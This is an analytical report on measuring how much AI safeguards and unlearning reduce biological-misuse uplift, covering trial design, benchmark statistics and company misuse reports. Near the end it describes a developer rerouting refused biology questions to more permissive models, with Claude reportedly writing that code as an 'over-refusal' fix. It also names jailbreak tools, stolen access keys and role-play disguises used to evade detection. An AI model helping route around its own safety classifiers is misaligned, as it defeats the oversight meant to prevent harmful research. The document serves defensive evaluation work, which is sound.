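Tacit knowledge is know-how that is hard to write down, such as how to keep a dish of cells free of contamination or recognise when an experiment is going wrong. If making biological weapons requires a lot of it, removing a model's written advice would prevent little misuse by novices.

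In *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) argue that the term "tacit knowledge" groups together skills of very different difficulty. They estimate that a person can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision or weeks without it, and can learn to follow a long procedure reliably in weeks to months. By their estimate, learning to adapt a procedure to new conditions takes months to years, and learning to diagnose an undocumented failure takes years. They argue that the simplest routes to biological misuse need only the easier skills. Mak also co-wrote the reanalysis, so the two pieces are not independent.

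Active Site's results support part of this argument. The organisers had expected growing cells to be difficult because scientists traditionally learn it from a mentor, yet 55 percent of the internet group managed it within eight weeks without a teacher. Models also gave the clearest benefit on this task. They were least useful for assembling DNA, where much of the difficulty lay in analysing sequences on a screen. If models could help only with book learning, one would expect the reverse.

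There is also good evidence for the opposing view, that lack of skill still holds novices back. Of the 29 people with a workable plan for the DNA, 17 failed to carry it out, despite having weeks to try and a well-stocked laboratory. Fewer than one in five people in either group produced the harmless virus. The high rating for YouTube suggests that novices needed to watch someone do the work, which a text-based model could not offer. Romero-Severson and colleagues, who saw novices struggle in person, still regard skill as one of the main barriers to making biological threats.

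Ho and Berg add that laboratory access is another practical obstacle besides physical skill. Virologists they cite say that well-equipped laboratories are expensive to run and hard to acquire without attracting attention. The Active Site trial supplied such a laboratory, so its results could overstate what a lone novice would achieve. Ho and Berg also mention the counterargument that many people already have access to suitable laboratories.

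Much of the disagreement is about which skills a dangerous project would require. If routine skills are enough, a novice may learn much of what they need in eight weeks of practice, and better advice could determine whether they succeed. If the project requires diagnosing unfamiliar failures, good instructions will help less, unless the model can diagnose the failures itself. A trial with harmless tasks cannot fully settle this, because its designers choose how much judgement the tasks require.

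People with some training already have the manual skills and can recognise bad advice. The Active Site paper suggests this as a reason why its results look so different from demonstrations in which AI has sped up the work of trained researchers. A biologist given the wrong pieces of DNA might have noticed before wasting a week on them. The same model, with the same benchmark score, could therefore give a biologist more uplift than a novice. The trial could not test this because it excluded anyone with much experience. Among the people it did include, it found no clear sign that prior biology experience changed how much the models helped them grow cells.

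### What the benchmarks still measure

Months before either study appeared, Ho and Berg warned that high scores would be hard to interpret. They examined the biological risk tests of eight AI companies in June 2025. Multiple-choice and similar benchmarks made up about 40 percent of Anthropic's tests, half of OpenAI's and 80 percent of Google DeepMind's. Models had already outscored human experts on most of the public benchmarks.

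Ho and Berg consider the VCT far more informative than WMDP, the usual benchmark for unlearning. The VCT's questions concern practical problems whose answers are difficult to find online, while many of WMDP's resemble science quiz questions. They suggest this is because WMDP's developers designed it to support unlearning research, not to measure laboratory ability. If they are right, unlearning is usually measured with one of the benchmarks least closely connected to what people can do.

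Like the Center for AI Safety, they think a low score is more informative than a high one. The Active Site results support their caution about high scores, because models that outscored virologists did not noticeably help novices complete the core tasks.

Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, a RAND study published in August, used item response theory to find out which questions still reveal anything about new models. The method estimates the ability of each model and the difficulty of each question from the pattern of right and wrong answers. In a common version,

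probability of a correct answer = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b))),

where θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty and a describes how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. Suppose a is 1.5. When a question's difficulty matches a model's ability, the model has a 50 percent chance of answering correctly, and one more unit of ability raises that to 82 percent. For a question three units easier, the same improvement raises the chance only from 98.9 to 99.8 percent, so the answer says almost nothing about whether the model has improved.

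Ellison and colleagues found that many benchmark tasks no longer separate the models, though a smaller set still does. Recent gains are concentrated in difficult tasks that people have theorised are relevant to real-world risk, so a rising average score can hide where a new model has improved. That relevance remains a theory until someone compares performance on those tasks with what people achieve.

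Questions that every new model answers correctly are no use for ranking those models, but they can still reveal a loss of knowledge after unlearning. Even a fall from 99 to 25 percent on such questions may do little to prevent misuse, however, because an attacker may easily find the same answers elsewhere. A fall on the difficult questions would be more informative.

### How the link changes with the model

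The DNA task shows how the same fall in a score could have different effects from one generation of models to the next. Success there took two steps, a workable plan and then competent work at the bench. The first row below comes from the reanalysis. The second supposes that better advice had given a workable plan to everyone who requested materials, and that they had then succeeded at the same rate:

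| | People with a workable plan | Success with such a plan | Success in the whole group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 models, observed | 29 of 77 | 41% | 16% |
| Better advice, supposed | 60 of 77 | 41% | 32% |

Suppose unlearning makes either set of models useless for this task, so that their users do only as well as the internet group, 18 percent of whom succeeded. The benchmark score might drop by 40 points in both cases. With the better models, the success rate would fall from 32 to 18 percent. With the 2025 models, it would go from 16 to 18 percent, which is not a reduction.

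The second row probably overstates the success rate of people with newly workable plans. If those 31 people succeeded only half as often as the original 29, overall success would be 24 percent. Unlearning would still reduce it by between 5 and 6 points, whereas it had no effect with the 2025 models.

The link between benchmark scores and success rates could also weaken again as models improve. Once everyone who tries has a workable plan, only help with the bench work can raise the success rate further. Removing some of a model's planning knowledge may then have no effect on success. An unlearning method that cuts a score from 95 to 80 percent might leave the advice good enough for every user, while a cut from 80 to 65 percent might start to ruin their plans. A straight line fitted to scores and success rates wouldn't show this difference, and neither would a trial that tested only one of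 the two cuts.

It is hard to run trials fast enough to keep up with such changes. Active Site's participants finished in August 2025, the results appeared in February 2026, and the reanalysis followed in November. By then, according to Rodriguez and colleagues, the wrong advice that had held back so many participants was already a problem of older models. A developer who relied on the trial to argue that models provide little uplift for unlearning to remove would have been describing models that attackers no longer had to use.

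## Designing a trial that could validate a removal metric

Most trials of AI uplift compare people who have a model with people who don't. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies*, interviewed 16 researchers about 16 such studies, 15 of which randomly assigned people to use a language model or go without. Such a trial can show that a model is useful, but not what happens when a developer removes some of the model's knowledge, because no participant uses the altered version.

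Refusals also occur in ordinary trials, but comparing participants who were refused with those who were not would not measure the effect of the refusals. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports that in a cybersecurity trial with 157 people, half of the participants with AI had a request refused, and 40 percent of those needed three or more follow-ups. Participants who get furthest into an attack probably ask the most sensitive questions and meet the most refusals, so refusals could correlate with success even if they hinder participants.

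Vaccaro and colleagues recommend at least three conditions for an uplift study: people alone, the model alone, and people with the model. The model-alone condition shows whether participants add anything or just pass on the model's work. The design also lacks a condition with an altered model.

### Three groups and two scores

The minimum design for a removal metric randomly assigns people to one of three groups:

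1. the comparator only, such as the internet and a current open-weight model;
2. the comparator plus the original, unsafeguarded model;
3. the comparator plus the safeguarded version of the same model.

Their success rates are C, M₀ and M₁, from which researchers can calculate the uplift and the proportion of it removed. Researchers also record the metric for both versions before anyone sees the participants' results. They must score the same versions that participants use, with the same filters and settings. Mahato similarly argues that evaluators should assess the whole route by which users reach a model, not one named filter.

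Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) describes a trial with all three groups. In it, 24 novices with scientific or technical backgrounds but no biology experience had up to 16 hours to write a plan for acquiring an infectious virus. Eight had only internet search, eight had a model without safeguards, and eight had a safeguarded model and a tool that applied a known jailbreak. The tool was included to test how useful the model remained once someone had got past its safeguards. Biosecurity specialists graded the plans. The group with the unsafeguarded model scored significantly higher than both others, and the safeguarded group scored about the same as the internet group.

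This is encouraging because the safeguards seem to have removed much of the model's value even from people who could bypass them. Because of technical problems, the safeguarded group also had three days instead of the two the others had, which should have helped it if anything. But Anthropic does not say that it assigned people at random, and it gives no scores in the text. With eight people in a group, a trial has an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference only if the difference is at least about one and a half standard deviations, so a safeguarded model that still gave substantial help could easily have passed. Anthropic also warns against assuming that other jailbreaks degrade a model as much.

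Even a much larger version of this trial would supply only one of the many pairs of model versions that validating a metric requires.

### Starting where there is uplift

On the Active Site trial's main measure, 5.2 percent of people with models succeeded, compared with 6.6 percent of those without, so the trial found no uplift for a safeguard to remove. If a third group had used a safeguarded model and 4 percent had succeeded, the formula would give a proportion removed of minus 86 percent. That would imply the safeguard had made the model more helpful, even though the people using the safeguarded model had the lowest success rate. The formula is meaningless when the uplift in its denominator is negative or zero.

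The cybersecurity trial had the same difficulty with its harder tasks, which nearly everyone failed with or without AI. On the easiest chain of attack steps, novices with AI finished 18 percentage points more often than novices without it, while the difference for people with technical backgrounds was 5 points. Most of Aguirre and colleagues' uplift estimates were not statistically significant, but it would be sensible to start testing a cyber safeguard with novices on the easiest chain.

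In biology, the best starting points are tasks on paper or on a computer. In the Scale AI and SecureBio study, models more than tripled novices' accuracy. Vaccaro and colleagues also list a trial in which Claude Opus 4 multiplied scores on written plans for acquiring a bioweapon by 2.5. A new trial will probably find somewhat less uplift than such studies did, because choosing a task for its impressive result partly selects for luck. A small two-group pilot can check for uplift before researchers recruit the third group.

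The cost of starting there is that the conclusion covers only that kind of task until a later laboratory trial tests it further.

### One pair of models, with 80 people in each group

The following numbers are invented. With 80 people in each group, 15 percent succeed with the comparator alone, 40 percent with the unsafeguarded model and 20 percent with the safeguarded one. The model's uplift falls from 25 points to 5, so

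proportion of uplift removed = 1 − (20 − 15) / (40 − 15) = 80 percent.

Each difference is uncertain:

| Quantity | Estimate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Uplift without the safeguard | 25 points | 12 to 38 |
| Uplift with the safeguard | 5 points | −7 to 17 |
| Fall in success due to the safeguard | 20 points | 6 to 34 |
| Proportion of uplift removed | 80% | 34% to 138% |

The last interval uses Fieller's method, which allows for error in both the numerator and the denominator of a ratio. The safeguard fairly clearly reduced success, since the interval for the fall in success excludes zero. The size of its effect is uncertain, because the results are compatible with it removing a third of the uplift or all of it.

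Four times as many people, 320 in each group, would narrow the interval for the proportion to 58 to 104 percent. Narrowing it to 10 points either way would take about 1,500 people in each group.

### How many people a rare success requires

Those figures assume that 40 percent of people succeed with the unsafeguarded model. Laboratory tasks can be much harder. If 6.6 percent succeed without a model, as in the Active Site trial, even detecting that a model doubles the rate takes a large trial. The usual formula for the number of people in each group is

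n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²,

where p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates, z₁ depends on how often researchers will tolerate a false alarm, and z₂ on how sure they want to be of detecting a real effect. With p₁ at 6.6 percent and p₂ at 13.2 percent, the number needed in each group is roughly:

| Chance of detecting a real doubling | 5% false-alarm rate | 0.5% false-alarm rate |
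|---|---|---|
| 80% | 320 | 540 |
| 95% | 525 | 800 |

Three groups of 320 would make 960 people, about six times as many as Active Site recruited. That would be enough only to detect the uplift, and measuring how much of it a safeguard removed would take more people.

Vaccaro and colleagues recommend a 95 percent chance of detecting an effect at the usual 5 percent false-alarm rate, because overlooking a dangerous model is worse than a false alarm. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*, whose 33 guidelines draw on medicine, psychology and other fields, instead recommends a 0.5 percent false-alarm rate for new causal claims, because false positives in a young field set bad precedents.

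A three-group trial can use a different false-positive rate for each of two comparisons. When researchers test whether the original model gives uplift, the dangerous error is to miss it, so the looser rate fits. When they test whether the safeguard reduced success, the dangerous error is to credit it with an effect it does not have, so the stricter rate fits.

Vaccaro and colleagues also suggest sizing the trial to detect the smallest effect that would be a safety concern, and give a fivefold increase as an example. From a baseline of 6.6 percent, about 53 people in each group would be enough to detect that increase, but a trial of this size would usually miss a doubling. Choosing a large effect reduces the number of participants needed, but it means deciding in advance that smaller effects don't matter.

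After a ten-person pilot, Romero-Severson and colleagues concluded that people vary too much, and outcomes are too hard to measure, for formal hypothesis tests to make sense in uplift studies. Instead of pursuing statistical power, they would keep detailed records of where participants succeed and fail. Such records are a good way to learn how a model helps someone, and they would improve the choice of task for a larger trial. But a removal metric is a numerical prediction, and observing ten people closely cannot show whether the number is right.

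Better designs can somewhat reduce the number of participants needed. A removal trial could rotate people through all three conditions, with a new task each time, much as the ten non-scientists in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* alternated between two. But someone who learns a technique from the unsafeguarded model will carry it into the next task. Testing whether an effect differs between groups, such as novices and experts, requires more people, however. The 2026 guidelines estimate that it takes about four times as many as testing the effect itself.

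### Showing that two groups do equally well

Anthropic's report uses the phrase "no statistically significant difference", which may only mean that the trial was small. To show that people with the safeguarded model do no better than people without it, a developer could instead use the equivalence tests that Vaccaro and colleagues recommend. Researchers first set a margin, the largest difference they would consider unimportant, and then test whether the data rule out anything larger.

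In the invented trial, 20 percent succeeded with the safeguarded model and 15 percent with the comparator. The difference is far from statistically significant, but the trial still fails an equivalence test with a 5-point margin, because the data are compatible with a difference of 15 points or more.

Only the upper side of the margin matters for safety, because a safeguarded model that makes people worse at the task endangers nobody. Even so, if the true success rate is 15 percent in both groups, researchers need about 630 people per group for an 80 percent chance of showing that the safeguarded group's rate is less than 5 percentage points higher. With a 10-point margin, they need about 160 per group.

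Very tight margins are practical only when no people are involved. Gringras, in *How Evaluation Conditions Shape Measured Safety*, tested six models with three scaffolds, the software that divides up a task and passes the parts to a model. Across 62,808 observations, two of the scaffolds proved equivalent to using the model directly, changing the rate of safe answers by less than 1 percentage point. The trial in the previous paragraph would need nearly 16,000 people per group to reach a 1-point margin.

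### Eight pairs of models

The second invented example repeats the comparison for eight pairs of models. In every pair, 40 percent of people succeed with the original model and 15 percent with the comparator. Seven of the eight altered versions come from increasingly strict data filtering. The eighth, H, comes from an unlearning method that mostly disrupts the model's answers to multiple-choice questions.

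| Pair | Fall in benchmark score (points) | Fall in uplift (points) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 2 |
| B | 10 | 3 |
| C | 15 | 8 |
| D | 20 | 9 |
| E | 25 | 14 |
| F | 30 | 14 |
| G | 35 | 20 |
| H | 40 | 3 |

On a graph with the fall in score along the bottom, pairs A to G lie close to a rising line, and H sits far below its right-hand end. Fitting the line with and without H gives very different verdicts:

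| | A to G | All eight |
|---|---|---|
| Fitted line for the fall in uplift | −1.7 + 0.59 × fall in score | 3.0 + 0.27 × fall in score |
| Trial-level R-squared | 0.96 | 0.27 |
| Surrogate threshold effect | 10 points | None |

From the first seven pairs, a developer could conclude that a method probably reduces uplift if it lowers the score by more than 10 points. With H included, no drop in score is large enough to support that conclusion, because the prediction band widens faster than the line rises and its lower edge never gets above zero.

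Dropping H because it spoils the result would be cheating. Researchers could legitimately analyse it separately because it uses a different kind of removal, but only if they had said before the trial that they would. The metric could then be validated for data filtering on the evidence of seven pairs, but the only pair for unlearning would count against it.

The example also leaves out measurement error. With 80 people in each group, each estimated fall in uplift would have a standard error of about 7.5 points, more than the real variation among pairs A to G. Even if the relationship were perfect, the R-squared would then typically be about 0.43. Raising it to 0.9 would require about 960 people in each group, or more than 15,000 for the eight pairs.

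Researchers could save most of that by making all eight altered versions from the same original model. One group would use the original, one would use the comparator, and eight would each use a different altered version, with about 450 people per group and 4,500 in total. Any error in the original model's success rate would move all eight points up or down together, which would shift the threshold but leave the R-squared unchanged. The result would apply to only one original model, so researchers would eventually need to test a second.

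### Harmless tasks and how to check them

Romero-Severson and colleagues list five properties of a good harmless stand-in for a dangerous task, in order of importance:

- **Safe.** No likely mistake creates a hazard, even one that involves mixing materials the instructions never mention together.
- **Resolving.** Very few people can do it without AI, which leaves room for a model to help.
- **Representative.** Someone in the threat model would need to do something similar, with similar equipment.
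- **Segmented.** People can attempt each part even if they failed the one before, so every participant provides data on every part.
- **Objective.** A measurement decides success, such as the amount of protein produced, and not an observer's impression.

They doubt that anyone can cheaply find a task that is both resolving and representative. They suggest taking a representative task and making it harder with a time limit, missing ingredients or mislabelled samples.

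A removal trial needs a sixth property, that the safeguard treats the stand-in task as it would treat the dangerous one. A model trained to refuse requests about dangerous viruses will still explain how to make bacteria produce insulin. If that were the task, the safeguarded and unsafeguarded groups would do equally well, and the safeguard would seem useless. In Anthropic's own tests, the share of items its classifiers blocked depended heavily on the subject. They blocked 64.6 percent of items from the WMDP benchmark and 72.3 percent from the Virology Capabilities Test, both of which leave out the most hazardous material, but 100 percent of items from an internal trial about planning an attack.

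Researchers can get around this in two ways. They can set planning tasks about real threats, as Anthropic did, and keep the plans secure. Or they can apply the same removal method to a harmless subject, for example by making a model unlearn how to produce insulin in bacteria, and test people on that subject. The second option is safer and easier to publish, but it tests the method rather than the product the public uses.

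Vaccaro and colleagues propose a way to check whether any stand-in task predicts the task it represents. Experts would rate each task on 18 features, such as its complexity, the programming or chemistry it requires, and how reversible its effects are. A formula would turn the ratings for two tasks into a similarity score. Researchers would then measure uplift on many pairs of tasks to find out how similar two tasks must be before uplift on one predicts uplift on the other.

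The idea is sensible but far from ready to use. In the main text of the proposal, a stand-in must explain more than 25 percent of the variation in the other task, but in the appendix it needs only a correlation of 0.25, which explains about 6 percent. In the worked example, a similarity of 0.78 gives an 88 percent chance that the stand-in is valid, but the same settings would give a 68 percent chance even with a similarity of zero. Vaccaro and colleagues say that the settings are only illustrative and must be replaced with real data.

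Trial data can come only from tasks that are safe enough to run. Researchers could check whether success at growing one harmless virus predicts success at growing another, and whether the prediction becomes less accurate as the tasks become less alike. They would still have to extrapolate from the most realistic permissible task to the dangerous one.

### Preregistration

Researchers can choose among so many metrics, question formats and definitions of success that at least one combination is likely to look impressive by chance. They can guard against this by registering their choices before they collect data. The registration should specify the metric and its scoring, the pairs of models, the main outcome, the equivalence margin and the rules for excluding participants. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) gives an example of how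 to define some of these choices. It turns developers' safety policies on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons into explicit criteria for who may take part, what they must plan, and what counts as material uplift, which has to be both statistically significant and large enough to matter.

Registering a trial lets readers see any later changes to its design. Active Site cut the amount of virus that counted as success to a fifth of the original figure after the trial had finished, but before the analysts knew who was in which group. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* reports the change and explains that participants had received too little DNA to reach the original target.

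A public record could also reveal dangerous details. Vaccaro and colleagues therefore propose that government AI safety institutes run a secure register, and that independent reviewers check each plan before the trial begins.

### Blinding and fixed versions

Participants in an ordinary uplift trial always know whether they have a model, because no placebo exists. In a removal trial, two of the three groups have a model, so researchers can hide which version each participant has. If the two versions look identical, expectations should affect both groups about equally. Frequent refusals may reveal the safeguarded version, so researchers should ask participants at the end which version they think they used.

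Graders are easier to blind. Active Site mixed samples from both groups before testing them, and two couriers with no role in the assessment collected them. For written work, the 2026 guidelines recommend removing identifying details, shuffling the order and checking that graders agree.

The model versions also have to stay fixed. Active Site gave participants GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 when they came out partway through the trial, which was reasonable for a study of what current AI could do for novices. In a removal trial, a mid-study upgrade to one version would mix the safeguard's effect with the upgrade's. Paskov and colleagues interviewed researchers who reported the same problem with safety filters that changed during a study.

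### Motivated participants

Most of the people who answered written questions in the Scale AI and SecureBio study earned an hourly wage with no reward for good answers. The researchers saw this as protection against cheating, since participants had little to gain from it. In a removal trial, the same pay arrangement would make safeguards look more effective than they are, because participants would have little reason to rephrase a refused request and would give up more easily than a determined attacker.

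*STREAM (ChemBio)* warns that good incentives may change performance dramatically. Active Site paid a bonus for completing the trial, and Anthropic pays up to $26,000 to people who find a reliable way past its classifiers. A removal trial could pay participants for each part of the task they complete. Researchers would then need to watch more closely for cheating, especially in the comparator group.

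But paying volunteers doesn't make them skilled at jailbreaking, so a fourth group could use the safeguarded model with a working jailbreak, as Anthropic's participants did. The difference between the third and fourth groups would show how much of the protection depends on attackers not having a jailbreak.

Skill with AI also changes over time. One researcher told Paskov and colleagues that studies often confuse how well people use AI for a task now with how well they will use it a few years after a model's release. Training everyone before the trial, as Active Site did, reduces the difference between present and later skill but can't eliminate it.

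### Forecasting between trials

Trials on this scale cannot accompany every new model. The regression that Vaccaro and colleagues propose for forecasting uplift between trials has the form

U = β₁ × BM₁ + β₂ × BM₂ + … + βₙ × BMₙ,

where each BM is a model's score on one benchmark and each β says how much that score contributes. Past trials supply the values of β. Apart from spot checks, a new model then needs a trial only if its forecast crosses a set threshold.

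A regression fitted to unaltered models cannot forecast the effects of removal, so a version for safeguards would predict the change in uplift from the changes in benchmark scores between the original and altered models. Researchers would then test its forecasts on removal methods not used to fit it. The first data would be the model pairs from a trial like the second example, and eight pairs could support one or two benchmarks as predictors at most.

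Existing trials also suggest that uplift is hard to reproduce. In Vaccaro and colleagues' list, access to Claude Sonnet 3.7 multiplied scores for bioweapon acquisition plans by 2.1 in one Anthropic trial and by 1.5 in another. Access to Claude Opus 4 multiplied scores by 2.5 on such plans and by 1.82 on a task about reconstructing a virus. The trials may have differed in their participants or grading, but the published details are too thin to tell. Variation between repeated trials of the same model limits how accurately any regression can predict uplift.

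### Cost, speed and ethics

The main constraint is participants' time. Active Site's 39 four-hour sessions come to 156 hours per person, so a laboratory trial with three groups of 320 would take about 150,000 hours. A planning task of up to 16 hours, like Anthropic's, would take up to about 15,000 hours for the same number of people. The ten-group trial of eight removal methods, with 4,500 people, would take up to 72,000 hours with the planning task and about 700,000 in the laboratory. It makes sense to test many pairs with the planning task first, then take two or three with very different scores into the laboratory.

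Trials of this size are unusual, but some have been run. The studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed had a median of 110 participants, but three had more than 1,000, and the largest had nearly 5,000. Several developers could share the cost if they agreed on common tasks.

The models will be out of date by the time a large trial ends. This matters less than it would in a trial of one product, because the aim is to learn how changes in score relate to changes in uplift. If that relationship holds for two generations of models, there is some reason to expect it in a third, and developers also need to know if it changes.

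Access to models may be a harder problem than money. Only the developer of a closed model has the versions with and without the removal, so independent researchers would have to make their own pairs from open-weight models. The 6.9-billion-parameter models that O'Brien and colleagues trained are probably too weak to help anyone much with a hard task, which would leave little uplift to remove.

The design also requires giving an unsafeguarded model to people chosen because they resemble potential attackers. Anthropic defends giving trusted testers such a model in limited cases, arguing that they need it to find out the most it can do. With a harmless task, the risk seems small if researchers vet participants, supervise the sessions and log every request. Planning tasks about real weapons are harder to justify, because participants learn from doing them. An ethics board approved Active Site's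 trial, and a separate panel that included national security experts decided whether its results were safe to publish.

Secrecy would be especially harmful to a validation study, because any metric would look valid if developers published the pairs in which score and uplift fell together and withheld the ones like H. Three of the 16 studies in the interviews were not expected to be published, for commercial or security reasons. A secure register would let auditors count the withheld pairs even when the public cannot see the details.

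## Using records of real misuse

Volunteers in a trial can only simulate attackers, but the developer of a hosted model can observe some real attackers after release because every request passes through its systems. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* describes how the company does this. Investigators get leads from automated detection tools, enforcement staff, outside partners and public sources. They work out what a user was doing and, if the evidence allows, who the user is. Then they ban the accounts, adjust the safeguards and sometimes share what they learned with governments or the public.

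These records provide much better evidence of what people attempted than of what they achieved. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a romance scam, very likely run from Cambodia, whose operators seemed to be working on hundreds of targets at a time and taking thousands of dollars a day. Those figures come from what the scammers typed into ChatGPT, and OpenAI could not check them. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes another Cambodian case, which investigators began looking into only after a lead from WhatsApp, and nobody knows the total losses.

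Google can also find misuse by investigating break-ins, which can reveal attacks made with any company's model. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) draws on break-in investigations by Mandiant as well as on misuse of Google's own Gemini models. In May 2026 Google reported the first zero-day exploit (an attack on a flaw that the software's maker does not yet know about) that it believes an attacker developed with AI. The attacker planned to use it widely, and Google says that finding the exploit early "may have prevented" this.

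### Anthropic's September 2026 report

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published on 10 September, covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026 in seven areas: cyber operations, influence operations, surveillance, scams and fraud, biological misuse, conventional weapons, and distillation (training another model on Claude's answers). The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026) calls it the company's most detailed account of misuse.

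Five of the cases concern biology:

| Work | Claude models named | What the biology classifier did |
|---|---|---|
| Grant application to make chikungunya virus spread better and evade immunity | None | Blocked the requests |
| Experiments adapting bird flu to mammals | Sonnet 4, Haiku 4.5 | Kept the work off stronger models, according to Anthropic |
| Grant application on how orthopoxviruses, the smallpox family, evade immunity | Opus 5 | Allowed it |
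| Atlas of venom toxins, with software to optimise them | None | Allowed most of it |
| Redesign of toxins for a national programme | None | Allowed most of it |

The users were working scientists, and Anthropic does not claim that any of them meant harm. The chikungunya project could have led to a vaccine or to a more dangerous virus. The project worried Anthropic partly because it was planned for a military research institute. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, told The New York Times that the company did not know whether anyone meant to use the work to make a weapon.

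These cases are therefore hard to use as outcome data. A study that took "biological misuse cases" as its true endpoint would count scientists who hid their location and worked on worrying subjects, some of whom may be developing medicines. Anthropic also searched 30 days of activity linked to adversarial state institutions and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. An analyst could count 35 cases for that month, or only three or four, depending on what they classify as misuse.

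### Why the strongest models have almost no cases

Only one of the published cases, a distillation case, involved Anthropic's most capable models, Claude Fable and Claude Mythos. Those models also have the strongest safeguards, but this alone doesn't show that the safeguards prevented misuse.

The bird flu case gives this some support. Over several weeks a researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Sonnet 4, and then with Haiku 4.5 after Anthropic retired Sonnet 4. Both are among the company's weakest models. Anthropic attributes the researcher's use of weak models to its classifiers, and judges that the researcher got mainly clerical help and much less uplift than a stronger model would have given. The attribution is plausible, but Anthropic describes no blocked attempts on stronger models, so the researcher may have chosen the weaker ones for other reasons.

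There are several other explanations for the general pattern, starting with exposure. Anthropic launched Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, according to its announcement *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, so the model was available for only about 12 of the 39 weeks that the September report covers. The general public cannot use Mythos 5 at all. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Anthropic's other models produced 20 publishable cases in the 39 weeks and that Fable had a fifth as many users. With equally strong safeguards and equally frequent misuse, the expected number of Fable cases is

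20 × 0.2 × (12 / 39) = 1.2,

and the chance of seeing none is about 29 percent. If investigators need six weeks to find and confirm a case, only the first six weeks of Fable's use count, and the chance of seeing none rises to 54 percent. An absence that likely says little about the safeguards.

Investigators may also have missed cases. The chikungunya researchers reached Claude through a platform that used a zero-data-retention service, which hid the content of their requests. A Chinese studio ran more than 4,700 fake dating personas on Claude with instructions that looked like ordinary role-play, and no single exchange revealed the fraud. Other criminals used stolen access keys, so their requests appeared under a legitimate customer's name. People could use the same methods with newer models.

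Companies also choose which cases to publish. Anthropic picked its most notable and novel cases and warns that they are not typical. OpenAI is selective too. Its *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) reports just over 40 networks disrupted and reported in the 20 months from February 2024, and its *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* (October 2026) covers two. Selecting for novelty could have left routine scams on Fable out of the record, but it is less likely to have left out serious cases, since the first serious misuse of a new flagship model would be very notable. For cyber operations, Anthropic says more broadly that it found no malicious activity on Fable or Mythos.

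Comparing harm areas gives a rough test of whether safeguards explain the absence of Fable cases. Anthropic describes extra protection on these models against biological and cyber misuse. If that protection were the explanation, Fable cases should still appear in other areas, such as scams and influence operations, but they are missing there too. A scammer who needs flirtatious messages has little use for the most capable model, and a biology classifier would not block those messages. Whatever explains the lack of scam cases may also explain part of the lack of biology cases.

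So the safeguards probably made some difference in biology, but we can't estimate how much from the September report. The remaining possibility, that people went to other companies' models, has more evidence behind it and comes up again below.

### More bans can mean more misuse or better detection

The number of accounts a company bans is the number of people misusing its model multiplied by the share it catches. In this invented example, bans double from one half-year to the next:

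| | People misusing the model | Share caught | Bans |
|---|---|---|---|
| First half-year | 1,000 | 30% | 300 |
| Second, if misuse doubled | 2,000 | 30% | 600 |
| Second, if detection doubled | 1,000 | 60% | 600 |
| Second, if misuse fell but detection improved more | 800 | 75% | 600 |

In the last row, a new safeguard could have cut misuse by a fifth, but anyone judging it by bans would think it had failed.

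Changes in detection can also affect the mix of recorded cases. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analyses 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. It gives each account a risk score from 0 to 100 by adding points for the threat the person poses, the model's contribution and the actual or potential impact. The share scoring medium or higher rose from 33.5 percent in the first half of that period to 56.1 percent in the second. The paper concludes that more people are misusing AI for hacking and doing riskier things with it, but acknowledges that better detection may have contributed.

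Better detection could plausibly explain the whole rise. The odds of a medium or higher score rose from 0.50 to 1.28. If behaviour had not changed, investigators would have had to become about two and a half times better at catching higher-risk users relative to low-risk ones. The 832 accounts are also a subset, chosen because investigators had enough detail to classify what each person did, and that detail may have become easier to get for some kinds of user.

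Some evidence suggests that behaviour really did change. The median account used 16 hacking techniques in both halves of the year, so investigators were probably not just recording more about everyone. Requests also shifted from writing malware towards work inside networks users had already entered. Such a specific shift fits a real change, but it would also fit detectors having got better at noticing that kind of work. Next year's figures will be even harder to interpret, because Anthropic has since used the study's findings to tune its detectors towards high-risk users.

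Companies could separate the two explanations by keeping one detector unchanged for years and reporting its counts alongside those of the current one. They could also plant test accounts that imitate misuse and measure what share their investigators find. A third option is a method ecologists use to estimate animal populations, which compares the results of two separate searches. Suppose detection tools find 300 accounts and outside tips point to 100, of which the tools had already found 60. This suggests that the tools catch about 60 percent of misuse, which would mean about 500 accounts in all, including 160 that nobody has found. The estimate is too low if both routes mostly find careless people, as they probably do.

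### Where blocked users go

Displacement is easier to document than deterrence, because people who give up leave no record of it. The chikungunya case is the best-documented example of displacement. Anthropic's classifier blocked the grant request, and in May 2026 the company banned the accounts behind the platform that served the researchers. The operator returned within days. The platform's developer then changed the platform to send biology questions to more permissive models, and wrote a test that failed if a question Claude would refuse reached Claude. Claude wrote much of this code, which the developer had presented as a fix for over-refusal. The chikungunya research continued, and Claude later helped edit its write-ups.

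Claude's refusal rate on those researchers' virology questions could have been 100 percent throughout. That rate would have measured how well the classifier worked, but it would not have shown that the researchers were getting answers elsewhere.

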